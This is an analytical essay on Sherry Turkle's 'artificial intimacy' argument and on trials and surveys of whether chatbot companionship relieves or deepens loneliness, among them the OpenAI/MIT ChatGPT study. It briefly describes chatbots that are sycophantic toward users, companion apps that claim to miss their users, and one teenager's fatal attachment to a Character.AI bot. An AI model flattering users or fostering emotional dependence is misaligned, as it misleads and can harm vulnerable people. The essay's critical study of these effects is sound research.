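Nurses and aides liked having Paro around, partly because it gave residents something to talk about. Helping people talk to each other is a benefit whether or not the robot cares about them. Residents' families liked it too, and many found it easier to leave a parent playing with a robot than staring at a wall. If those visits became shorter, the robot displaced human company by changing the family's behaviour rather than Ruth's, and a questionnaire about Ruth's attachment to Paro would not measure that. Turkle doesn't report whether the visits got shorter.

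### Recent users of chatbots

Turkle's material on today's chatbots comes from interviews, demonstrations and her own use. In June 2025 she posted an open call (Turkle, 2025) for people who talk to AI, especially lawyers, doctors, IT workers and parents who use it with their children. People who volunteer probably have more to say about their chatbot than the average user.

Many of her interviewees say they use chatbots to practise for a difficult conversation with a boss or a lover. Turkle calls this a myth. In an interview quoted in MIT News' *Maybe Chatbots Shouldn’t Get to Say ‘I’ or ‘Me’*, she says that in the "warm soup of total acceptance", talking to the chatbot becomes the goal. She could be right, and researchers could check fairly easily by asking people a month later whether they had the conversation. The woman with the stolen work might rehearse with ChatGPT and then speak to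 her colleague, which would be augmentation, or she might feel so much better after rehearsing that she never does.

In June 2024 Turkle demonstrated ChatGPT's new voice to classmates at her college reunion. She told it that the reunion was emotionally difficult, and a warm male voice sympathised. She spent the rest of her talk arguing that chatbots can't know or hear us. Over the following days, she writes in *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, a preface to the tenth-anniversary edition of her 2015 book, her classmates wanted her help installing the chatbot and didn't want to discuss her argument.

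Turkle has felt the attraction herself. Her mother died in 1968, when Turkle was a student, after hiding her cancer from her daughter. More than fifty years later, a research associate gave ChatGPT Turkle's memoir and told it to play her mother. *How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives* (So, 2026) reports that Turkle found the answers sentimental and full of clichés. Even though she knew nobody was there, she couldn't stop reading them and found herself asking why her mother had left her father.

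### From attachment to artificial intimacy

Turkle calls what these products offer "artificial intimacy". Her argument, which she set out in a 2024 essay for MIT and developed in a 2026 book named after the term, has four steps:

1. People become attached to machines that ask for care or seem to give it.
2. The machine's empathy is a performance, because nothing is at stake for the machine.
3. People come to accept the performance as enough.
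4. Relationships with people, which involve demands and disagreement, then seem worse by comparison.

Turkle's fieldwork leaves little doubt that people become attached to sociable machines. Furbies and Tamagotchis drew children in because they needed care, and she concluded from studying them that "we love what we nurture". ChatGPT, like ELIZA, gives attention instead of requiring it, so her toy studies are less relevant to general-purpose assistants than to AI companions that claim to miss their users.

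Turkle calls a machine's performance of empathy "pretend empathy." For her, real empathy means putting yourself in someone's place, caring that you are there, and committing to stay. According to a summary of her 2024 essay, GiveCare wiki's *Turkle — Who Do We Become When We Talk to Machines?*, she thinks developers are trying to pass a Turing test for empathy, in which a machine succeeds by saying the right thing. A chatbot has no body, has never grown up and doesn't fear illness or death. It makes no difference to the chatbot whether the user turns away to make dinner or to attempt suicide. Current assistants do respond very differently when a user tells them one or the other, but that doesn't answer her point that neither outcome would be good or bad for the machine.

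Turkle answers the objection that a friend may also fail to care. She says we can at least be disappointed in a friend, who was capable of caring, whereas with a robot there was never anything to be disappointed about.

Turkle's evidence that people accept the performance comes from cases in which they know they are talking to a program and it makes no difference. Turkle and Pataranutaporn discuss Sewell Setzer, a Florida teenager who died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. They write that he lost track of the fact that it did not exist, despite a warning above the chat that characters make everything up. This is an inference about one boy's state of mind in an extreme case. The classmates at the reunion are probably more typical, and wanting an app on your phone doesn't mean you accept it as a friend.

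The last step is about friction. The woman's sister might be tired or might say that the colleague has a point, whereas ChatGPT never gets tired and, if it is sycophantic, will rarely defend the colleague. "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver," Turkle says in Hayes's *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are* (2026). She values friction because she thinks people learn empathy by dealing with others who differ from them and push back. In 2007 she explained the danger using the ideas of the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut, who described fragile people treating someone else as part of themselves and needing that person to match their every mood. Other people inevitably disappoint them, so a machine that never did would have an advantage over any human being.

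### Why she draws the line at friendship

Turkle objects to particular uses of AI rather than to AI in general. Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023) contrasts uses such as cleaning a house or helping to read a CT scan with the promise to be a good friend, where she advises drawing a hard line. The distinction makes sense given her premises, because a program that finds a tumour has done everything the patient wanted from it, but part of what we want from a friend is that the friend cares, and no quality of output supplies that. Turkle describes an older attitude to AI, which held that simulated thinking may be thinking but simulated love is never love.

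Turkle also wants chatbots to stop calling themselves "I". In Laine Perfas's *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* (2026), she calls their use of the first person their "original sin", because there is no "I" and people instinctively respond as if there were. Dropping the word would be honest, but her own fieldwork suggests it might not change how people respond very much, since Ruth believed Paro was sad even though it can't speak.

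### What trials can test

Researchers can test whether people get attached to sociable machines, accept pretend empathy as enough and then think less of their friends. They could assign people at random to use a chatbot or not, and later ask both groups how much they had enjoyed an evening with a friend. If the chatbot users enjoyed it just as much, that would count against Turkle's view. OpenAI and MIT have run a trial that measured whether people's preferences shifted from people to AI, and other studies have tracked loneliness among users of AI companions over time.

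Turkle also makes the moral claim that the relationship is deficient even when the user is content. In 2007 she asked whether an attachment built on a fiction could be pleasant and still harm us morally. Because her claim already allows for happy users with plenty of friends, a trial that found them would not refute it, and evidence that chatbots make people lonelier would not prove it.

### Does it matter if nobody cares?

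The most direct reply to the moral claim is that support has value if a person feels it, whatever produces it. "In Praise of Empathic A.I.," a paper by the psychologist Paul Bloom and three co-authors, argues that AI might in some ways be better company than many real people, and that critics should consider what it could offer the lonely. Turkle herself says, according to MIT News, that relationships with chatbots can be beneficial, though they may create unrealistic expectations of real ones.

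Suppose the woman's sister finds her tedious and only pretends to care. The phone calls would be just as comforting until the woman found out, but most people wouldn't want to be in her position. This suggests that, as Turkle says, we want more from a sister than the feeling of support. But the sister is deceiving the woman, whereas the woman knows that ChatGPT is a program. A diary or a novel may be a better comparison, since both can console people without caring about them, and few people object to that. So Turkle seems right that a chatbot is deficient as a friend, but it doesn't follow that the comfort is bad, or that people are mistaken to enjoy it if they don't confuse it with friendship. Whether they can keep comfort and friendship apart for long is an empirical question, and the children who went straight back to Cog are a reason to doubt that they can.

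Another challenge to the moral claim is that Turkle may be wrong about the machine. Gleick describes how the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins spent hours talking to Claude and decided that it was conscious, although Claude had told him it didn't know whether it had an inner life. In 2007 Turkle left open whether robots might one day deserve the feelings they evoke, but she now says flatly that nobody is there. Even if Dawkins were right, consciousness alone wouldn't refute Turkle's premise, since a stranger on a train is conscious and may not care about us at all. The machine would also have to care what happened to the user.

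Many users would otherwise have no company at all. The empirical worry about displacement doesn't apply to them, because a chatbot can't take time from friends they don't have. The moral claim still applies, because a substitute can be better than nothing and still be poor. But their lack of company does weaken the case for rejecting such companions outright, since taking away Ruth's seal would not have brought back her son.

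Turkle replies that the shortage of company is partly a choice. She says society cuts funding for therapy and social work, spends the money on data centres and then offers lonely people a chatbot. She may be right about budgets, but that doesn't help someone who is alone tonight. Her stronger point is that cheap artificial company could make the cuts easier to defend. A trial that assigns individuals to use a chatbot couldn't detect this harm, because it would fall on everyone who depends on those services, including people who never use a chatbot.

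She also tells the story of Richard, a former colleague whom a car accident had left severely disabled. He told her that anyone in his position who was looking for a robot was really looking for a person and couldn't find one. One of his carers had pulled him by the hair and another had dragged him by his tubes, and he said a robot would never do that. He still preferred a cruel carer to a robot, because she had a story he could find out about. His answer shows that some people value human contact for reasons other than comfort. But other patients might well choose the robot, and it would be hard to argue that they were wrong.

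Defenders of AI companions also say that adults have the right to choose their own relationships. That is a good argument against banning companions, but it doesn't refute either of Turkle's claims, because people can freely choose things that are bad for them or second-rate. The argument is also weak for children, and for someone who asked for help with an email and never chose a companion. In her preface, Turkle mostly appeals to people as "empowered consumers" who can turn back to conversation, so she and her critics may disagree less about freedom than they seem to.

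Turkle's empirical warning, unlike her moral claim, depends on numbers that interviews can't provide. According to the description of her book on MIT STS's *Artificial Intimacy* page, nearly a third of US adults rely on AI for companionship and emotional support. Pew's 2026 survey found far fewer, even though it counted everyone who had ever used a chatbot for these purposes, a broader group than those who rely on one.

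Interviews are also weak evidence about causes. The graduate student was ready to give up her boyfriend for a robot that didn't exist yet, so using it could not have put her off human relationships. Weizenbaum's students distrusted other people before they confided in ELIZA. Chatbots may make human relationships seem worse, or they may attract people who already find those relationships hard, or both. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to randomly assign who uses a chatbot and how.

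## The four-week trial of ChatGPT by OpenAI and MIT

MIT's Media Lab and OpenAI ran a trial in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days, with the way they used it randomly assigned. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The first version, from March 2025, reported that voice and topic affected people's loneliness and dependence, but a revised version from that October found no such effects. In both versions, people who chose to talk for longer ended up worse off. The cause of this result is the hardest to establish, because the trial did not assign how much people used the chatbot.

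### What the participants did

The researchers recruited people across the United States through an online research service and paid them $100 each, according to Forbes' *Emerging Research Reveals Psychosocial Twists About AI Chatbots And Human Minds*. They asked everyone to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and assigned each person at random to one of three modes:

- text, with ChatGPT's default behaviour;
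- a neutral voice, with a more professional manner;
- an engaging voice, which was more expressive in tone and more responsive in what it said.

They also assigned each participant one of three kinds of conversation, which made nine groups of about 109 people. The personal group got a new prompt each day, such as asking ChatGPT to help them reflect on what they were most grateful for. The non-personal group got prompts on topics such as how historical events shaped modern technology. The open-ended group could talk about anything.

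Participants talked for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, so most of them talked for roughly as long as the researchers were paying them to. The lightest user averaged about one minute and the heaviest almost 28. More than two-thirds had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, and a similar share had never used a companion app. The trial therefore mostly followed people who were new to this kind of conversation. That makes it useful for studying how a habit begins, but it included few people who already had one.

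The trial also had a high dropout rate, with only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled finishing it. If the people who disliked the daily chats left, those who remained were more comfortable with the chats than the full group that enrolled. If more people quit because of one mode than another, the final groups were no longer fully comparable, even though participants had been assigned at random.

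### The four outcomes

Fang and colleagues measured four outcomes by questionnaire. Loneliness is how lonely and isolated a person feels. Socialisation is contact with family and friends, so a person can score well on it and still feel lonely. Emotional dependence is distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Problematic use is excessive or compulsive use that damages health or social life.

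| Outcome | Scale | Average at first measurement | Spread between people (standard deviation) | Difference at the end for one standard deviation more daily time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 2.22 | 0.77 | +0.03 |
| Socialisation | 0 to 5 | 3.23 | 0.92 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | 1.45 | 0.73 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | 1.20 | 0.35 | +0.04 |

The last column gives the March paper's comparison between people who differed in daily time but had the same score at the first measurement. These differences are small. The loneliness questionnaire has eight questions, so a difference of 0.03 in its average equals about a quarter of one step on one question. Dependence, the outcome most relevant here, shows the largest difference relative to the spread between people, but it is only about a seventh of a standard deviation. For someone three standard deviations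 above the average in daily time, the fitted line implies about 0.3 points more dependence, but few participants spent that much time.

The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after participants had chatted with ChatGPT for a week, because nobody can depend on a chatbot they have barely used. So if someone became attached in the first few days, the researchers counted that attachment as part of the baseline.

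Across all the groups, loneliness and socialisation both fell very slightly over the month. Because there was no group without a chatbot, we can't tell whether ChatGPT comforted people or kept them at home. Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

### What happened to the effects of voice and topic

The March version reported that, among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time each day, both voice modes left people less lonely and less dependent than text did. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. Even taken at face value, these differences were small. The largest was 0.11 points on the five-point dependence scale.

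The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effects. Some later work still relies on the old result. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026), for example, cites the trial as showing that mode and conversation type influenced dependence.

The error in the March paper probably came from counting each participant five times. This is an inference from the degrees of freedom in its regression table, which are roughly the number of observations minus the number of quantities the model has to estimate. With 981 people and nine such quantities, the figure should be 972, but the table lists 4,896, which is exactly five times 981, minus nine. Counting people five times hardly changes the estimated differences, but it makes them look about 2.2 times (the square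 root of five) as precise as they are. The March paper gave a *p*-value of 0.005 for the loneliness difference between the neutral voice and text, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large once in 200 trials. After correction, chance would produce it about once in five. A separate weekly analysis in the same paper had already shown no significant effect of the assigned condition.

The March comparison had another weakness. It held daily time constant, but the assigned mode had changed how long people used ChatGPT. Texters averaged 4.35 minutes a day and people with the engaging voice averaged 6.16. Eight minutes a day is therefore further above average for a texter than for someone using the engaging voice, so matching them on time compares an unusually keen texter with a more ordinary voice user. If keen users do worse for any reason, voice will look better than it is.

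The difference in time is the trial's clearest result about design, because participants were assigned to modes at random. It is weaker evidence that voice is more absorbing, since the same exchange takes longer to hear than to read. Comparing the two voices is fairer, and people spent about 36 seconds a day longer with the engaging voice than with the neutral one. If that difference is real, it is a small example of how a company can raise engagement by changing a chatbot's manner.

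### Heavy use and worse outcomes

The revised paper still reports that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer had worse outcomes, whatever their group. The researchers did not assign people to talk for longer, so this finding is no better evidence of cause and effect than a survey that follows the same people over time.

Here are four invented users. The researchers would see the first four columns. The last three show how lonely each person would have been after chatting for only five minutes a day, under three assumptions about long chats.

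| User | Loneliness at start | Minutes a day | Loneliness at end | At 5 minutes, if long chats harm | At 5 minutes, if they do nothing | At 5 minutes, if they help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 2.6 | 5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| C | 2.0 | 15 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| D | 2.6 | 15 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

In the first case, the chatbot made C and D lonelier. In the second, both went through a breakup in the second week, which made them lonelier and left them with empty evenings to fill. In the third, the breakup would have made them even lonelier without the long chats. The visible data are the same in all three cases, and in a regression that controls for starting loneliness, heavy users end up 0.4 points lonelier.

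Initial loneliness looks unlikely to explain heavier use. The revised paper, quoted in Forbes, reports that people who were lonelier or less social at the start "did not voluntarily spend more time daily using the chatbot". The table reflects this, since C and D started no lonelier on average than A and B. But starting scores can't rule out the effect of something that happened during the month.

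The random assignment gives an indirect test of whether longer use is harmful. The engaging voice got people to talk for almost two minutes longer than text did, and because the groups were assigned at random, events such as breakups shouldn't explain the difference. If the extra minutes were harmful, the voice group should have ended up a little worse off, but the revised paper detected no difference. This is slight evidence against harm. But two minutes is a small increase, the expected harm would be too small for the trial to detect reliably, and a warm voice might do some good that offsets it. A better trial would assign some people to five minutes a day and others to thirty.

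### Who became more dependent

Dependence after the first week was the best predictor of dependence at the end. People who scored one point higher after that week scored about three-quarters of a point higher at the end. Among personal characteristics, trust in the chatbot predicted dependence in both versions of the paper. In the revised version, social attraction (roughly, how much someone would like the chatbot as a friend) also predicted dependence, and both traits were linked to problematic use. People with a stronger tendency to become attached to others ended the month lonelier.

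OpenAI warns in its summary that the trial cannot establish causation for any of these traits. Trust could come before dependence, or people may trust the chatbot more because they have come to need it. Social attraction is even harder to separate from the outcome, because wanting a chatbot as a friend is similar to feeling that you need it. These traits may still be useful for deciding whom to watch more closely, but the trial doesn't show that making users trust ChatGPT less would protect them.

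### The small group of heavy users

The trial's heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day on ChatGPT. OpenAI and the MIT researchers also analysed ordinary ChatGPT traffic to learn about people who use it much more than that, and reported the results in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*.

The researchers had a language model read more than 3 million conversations and answer set questions about them, so that no human had to read them. The model first checked for five broad themes, such as loneliness or possible dependence. If it found one, it looked for particular behaviour, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name. The researchers also followed about 6,000 heavy users for three months. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode on at least one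 day. A single day of heavy use was enough to keep a person in the power-user group for the rest of the study, so the group probably mixes people with a settled habit and people who used it heavily only for a short time.

Nearly all the emotional signs were more common in power users' conversations, and a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of them. But the two groups gave similar survey answers. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to feel distressed if its voice or personality changed. Only a minority of either group saw it as a friend or preferred it to talking face to face. The survey answers might differ less than the conversations because heavy users underestimate their attachment. The most attached users may also have ignored the survey, which appeared as a pop-up on the website,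 while Advanced Voice Mode had first come out only on phones.

The traffic could also easily mislead someone into thinking that voice makes people emotional, because users chose for themselves whether to type or speak. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most emotional signs were between three and ten times as common in voice as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to text or voice, text conversations contained the most emotional content, according to the passage that Forbes quotes. People outside the trial probably use text for spreadsheets, code and homework, and more often choose voice when they want to chat.

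Much of the emotional use comes from a small share of users, so the trial's averages are a poor guide to the people most at risk. If a hundred users in a million were very attached, they would barely change any average, and a sample of 981 might include none of them. Researchers can't ethically assign someone to become that attached, so to study this group they will have to rely on traffic data, case histories and studies that follow users over time.

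### Stumbling into support

In June 2026, Shi and colleagues, two of whom worked on the trial, used it to make a broader argument. They claim that emotional support usually begins during some other task and that it is path dependent, meaning that earlier choices make some later choices easier and others harder. If the woman with the email finds ChatGPT comforting as well as useful, she will remember that the next time she is upset, and each good experience makes calling her sister seem like more of an effort.

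The researchers' main evidence comes from asking participants at the start and end of the trial whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. In the personal group, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. In the open-ended group, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. The non-personal group hardly changed.

Shi and colleagues write only "%" and don't state the starting shares, so it is unclear whether these figures are relative changes or percentage points. If 20% of a group had preferred AI at the start, a rise of 11.6 percentage points would bring that share to 31.6%, while a relative rise of 11.6% would bring it to 22.3%.

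If participants had to choose either a human or an AI, every percentage point one side lost would go to the other, and the two changes would be the same size. The reported changes differ. Relative percentages could differ under a forced choice, but the share preferring a human at the start would then have been about 53% in the personal group and 64% in the open-ended group, a surprisingly wide gap between groups formed at random. So participants probably had a third option, such as no preference, or rated humans and AI separately. Either format is compatible with both percentage points and relative percentages, so preferences moved towards AI in both groups, but the shift could be modest or large.

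This result has an advantage over the one about heavy use, because the researchers assigned the topics. If personal conversations changed preferences more than non-personal ones did, the conversations probably caused the difference. The result is also the trial's most direct evidence on Turkle's worry that people come to prefer the machine. It isn't evidence of displacement, though, since the revised paper reports no detectable difference in how much the groups socialised. People might start to prefer AI and later see less of their friends, or they might prefer it for some problems and see their friends as often as before. The answers could also reflect familiarity, since someone who has spent a month discussing gratitude with ChatGPT on a researcher's instructions may just find it less strange to talk to AI about personal matters.

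A shift in preference can also be sensible. People who expect a chatbot to be useless with a personal problem and then find that it helps ought to revise their view, and relying on it as a result would not yet be dependence.

The trial gives less support to the idea that people begin seeking comfort from AI by accident. The researchers gave the personal group a personal topic every day, so those participants didn't drift into one from a task. The non-personal group came closest to using ChatGPT as a general assistant, and its preferences barely changed. That doesn't refute Shi and colleagues, since a conversation about the history of technology is much less likely to turn personal than a request for help with an email to a colleague who has stolen your work. To test their claim, researchers would need to give people emotionally charged tasks and measure how many conversations turn personal,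 and whether the people who had those conversations later came back for comfort.

Shi and colleagues want rules for companion chatbots to clearly cover general-purpose assistants, and they want an assistant to tell users when it detects that a conversation has moved from a task to emotional support. The trial supports the first proposal reasonably well, because ordinary ChatGPT shifted participants' preferences without being instructed to act as a companion. The trial didn't test whether notifying users would have any effect.

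### How far the results carry

Four weeks is a short time for friendships to change, since a friend who gets fewer calls may take months to stop calling back. Every participant also used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Newer models may be more absorbing or better at encouraging people to go back to their friends, and we can't determine which from this trial.

OpenAI also helped to study its own product, and four of the eleven authors worked there. MIT Media Lab says the trial was pre-registered, meaning the researchers filed their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The published findings don't flatter the company much, since they link heavy use to loneliness. OpenAI's involvement is a bigger problem for the traffic study. Outsiders can use the published classifiers on other conversations, but they can't check the results on the same ones, because OpenAI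 holds the logs.

A later trial by Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, included the comparison without AI that the ChatGPT trial lacked. For two weeks, participants texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted a randomly chosen first-year university student, or wrote a short journal entry. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that texting a student daily reduced loneliness and that texting Sam did not bring the same benefits. This makes it less likely that the chatbot caused the small fall in loneliness among ChatGPT users. It also suggests that a chatbot is a poor substitute even for a stranger, at least when the stranger is willing to text every day, which lonely people can't usually arrange.

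In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested a companion chatbot with 183 people and found no significant effect on their social health or relationships after 21 days. This agrees with the revised ChatGPT result, though a trial this small could have missed a small effect. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it had affected their relationships more. Those who wanted more social connection tended to see it that way, but lonelier participants did not. The trial did not randomly assign how human people thought the chatbot was, so this finding has the same weakness as the link between long chats and loneliness.

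## Studies that follow users of AI companions over time

AI companions might relieve loneliness, cause it, or attract people who were already lonely. All three could be true of the same person, and a survey taken on a single day can't separate them. To separate them, researchers have to measure the same people repeatedly or decide at random who gets a chatbot. They have now done both, in studies lasting from 15 minutes to a year. Longer studies tend to have less favourable results.

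### Relief after a single conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence in favour of companions. People felt less lonely after talking to an empathetic chatbot for 15 minutes. This reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos did.

The researchers also varied the chatbot to find out why it worked. A chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect, according to Knowledge at Wharton, and one that was helpful but not empathetic reduced loneliness slightly. A chatbot that was helpful, empathetic and friendly reduced it most. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot works mainly because users feel heard.

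They then had people talk to a chatbot every day for a week. The reported statistics imply 2,198 sessions, which fits seven each for 314 people. On average, loneliness was a fifth of a standard deviation lower after a session than before it. But loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, and the researchers suggest this may be because the daily check-ins themselves felt caring. People who had just chatted were still less lonely than the control group on most days.

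De Freitas's later paper, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), describes this relief as acute rather than durable because it did not build up from one session to the next. Feeling better for an hour is worth having for someone who is alone at night, but it doesn't show how that person will feel in six months.

### Which came first

Suppose researchers ask the same people every month how lonely they are and on how many days they talked to a chatbot for company. They can then fit two equations:

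loneliness next month = *a* × loneliness this month + *b* × AI use this month + everything else

AI use next month = *c* × AI use this month + *d* × loneliness this month + everything else

The numbers *a* and *c* allow for the tendency of lonely people to stay lonely and of users to remain users. *b* is positive if chatbots cause loneliness and negative if they relieve it. *d* is positive if lonely people turn to chatbots.

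Suppose two men both rate their loneliness at 5 out of 10 in March, but one never uses a chatbot and the other uses one on ten days. If *b* is 0.05, the user will on average be half a point lonelier than the non-user in April. Suppose instead that *b* is zero and *d* is 1, so each extra point of loneliness adds a day of chatbot use the following month. Someone at 8 in March will then use the chatbot on five more days in April than someone at 3 who had been using it equally often. A one-off survey in April would find that heavier users are lonelier, but this would be reverse causation, because loneliness increased chatbot use and chatbot use had no effect on loneliness.

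The equations can still mislead if something else, such as a breakup, raises both loneliness and AI use. They can also mislead if the measure of loneliness is rough. Suppose Ana and Beth both rate their loneliness at 5 in March. Ana is usually a 6 and has had a good week, while Beth is usually a 4 and has had a bad one. Ana probably uses the chatbot more, because she is generally lonelier. In April they are back to their usual 6 and 4, and it looks as if the chatbot made Ana lonelier.

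*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) used repeated surveys to study whether each predicts the other. Hedrih (2026) describes the surveys in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Folk and Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times, four months apart, and 979 people answered every time. In each survey, 26% to 30% had recently used a chatbot for social purposes, which included seeking company and asking for advice on life decisions.

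Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation and with a broader measure of social connection. On the single question, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use felt more isolated four months after that. Folk says in 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* that both effects were small and about the same size. On the broader measure, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but greater use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected.

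So the evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says she thinks the two measures differ because feelings of isolation come and go, whereas a sense of being connected is part of a more stable self-image, which a few months of chatting wouldn't change much. That is plausible, but the problem with Ana and Beth could produce the same pattern, because one question is usually a rougher measure than a full questionnaire.

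Folk and Dunn also asked about breakups, moves, new relationships and new babies. None of these events was followed by greater chatbot use, so a breakup is less likely to explain the result. But smaller changes in people's lives could still explain it, so Folk avoids the word "spiral". He and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about them.

### A year on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They asked how much chatting had become part of users' daily lives ("intensity"), how much users turned to the chatbots for companionship, and how much users confided in them.

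Social use tended to persist and spread. People who chatted more intensively at the start used the chatbots more for companionship a year later and confided in them more, even after the researchers controlled for how much they did both at the start. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. This is stronger support than the four-week ChatGPT trial gave for Shi and colleagues' claim that people drift into emotional use. But Character.AI is built around characters, so its users start closer to emotional use than someone who wants help with an email.

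People who were more engaged at the follow-up also had lower well-being than their earlier well-being would predict. Engagement at the start had no significant independent link to later well-being. The link is therefore largely between engagement and well-being measured in the same survey, and people might have been chatting more because their year had gone badly.

Zhang and colleagues think that AI companions lower well-being by displacing time with other people. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things passes through a third, called the mediator. Their mediator was time spent with other people in person.

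For someone one standard deviation above average in intensity, the estimates are:

- time with other people was 0.17 standard deviations lower;
- each standard deviation of time with other people went with about 0.14 standard deviations of extra well-being;
- the part of the link that passes through time with other people is therefore 0.17 × 0.14, or about 0.02 standard deviations of lower well-being;
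- the remaining part was about 0.06.

Zhang and colleagues write that less time with people "mainly" explains the link, because the remaining part was not statistically significant. But that remaining part is estimated at 0.06, while the part explained by less time with people is estimated at 0.02, only about 30% of the link. All of these estimates are small.

A larger share wouldn't prove cause either. The researchers asked about time with other people only at the follow-up, so they don't know whether anyone had started seeing less of their friends. A year later, the woman who asked for help with an email might chat every night, rarely see her sister and be unhappy. She may have chosen the chatbot over her sister. Her sister may have moved to another city, which left the woman unhappy and her evenings empty. Or she may have become depressed, withdrawn from her sister and turned to the chatbot.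 The mediation analysis could give the same numbers in all three cases, but only in the first did the chatbot displace time with her sister.

Three surveys would have helped, because the researchers could then have measured AI use before any change in contact, and contact before any change in well-being. The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they were no longer active on the website where the researchers had recruited them. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and had chatted less intensively than those who dropped out. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but acknowledge that they can't correct for differences they didn't measure.

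### When researchers decide who gets a chatbot

Random assignment makes life events that could affect loneliness, such as a sister moving away, equally common on average in the groups being compared. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked randomly chosen French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants.

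At the end of the month, the AI group was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family. The study is the strongest evidence so far that talking to AI about personal matters can make people lonelier, and direct evidence that AI can displace time with other people. It also shows that people can enjoy conversations that are bad for them, since the AI group had found theirs pleasant.

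Fréget and colleagues calculated in their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) that 8,000 participants would let them detect a difference as small as about 0.06 standard deviations. A statistically significant effect in a trial this large could therefore be too small for most people to notice.

The plan also set out rival predictions. Daily conversations might help people reflect and encourage them to see others, or they might replace time with other people and make users dwell on their problems. The results fit the pessimistic predictions. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, making someone less inclined to call a friend or go out to dinner.

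The control group had no daily task, so the trial can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of spending a month thinking about your problems. A third group that wrote a diary on the same topics would have helped. Participants also knew which group they were in, and someone who believes that chatbots isolate people might report feeling lonelier, though that belief would explain less about how many dinners they ate alone. Many of the participants would probably never have chosen to discuss their feelings with AI, so people who seek it out may react differently.

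In Guingrich and Graziano's 21-day trial, half the participants chatted with the companion app Replika for at least ten minutes a day, while the control group played word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots as proof that they had done their task, and 155 of the 183 finished the trial. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness. This is compatible with the French result, because a trial with about 78 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more.

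The chatbot group wanted company more than the control group after one week and after two, but not after three. After one week, the chatbot group averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale and the control group 1.46. Chatting may have made people more interested in human contact, or it may have left them feeling they had too little of it. The survey measured whether people wanted someone to talk to, support or company at that moment, not whether they then looked for it.

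Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to say it had helped their relationships, but they did not score significantly higher on a separate questionnaire about their social lives. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that ask users whether a companion has been good for them.

Four weeks after the trial ended, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had continued, and 65 people in each group replied. In the Replika group, 14 (22%) had kept chatting after the trial, and six said they were still doing so. In the word-game group, 40 (62%) had kept playing. So Replika didn't become a habit for most people who tried it, but word games like Wordle are unusually good at getting people to return, and the participants had joined a paid study rather than sought out a companion. The survey doesn't show whether any of the six had become dependent on Replika.

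### A chatbot against a stranger

Li and colleagues' trial with 296 first-year students tested whether feeling heard is enough to reduce loneliness. Petrova reports that the trial's supportive chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the students' human partners did. But according to 404 Media, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and by about 2% among those who texted Sam. Writing one sentence a day in a journal reduced loneliness as much as texting Sam did.

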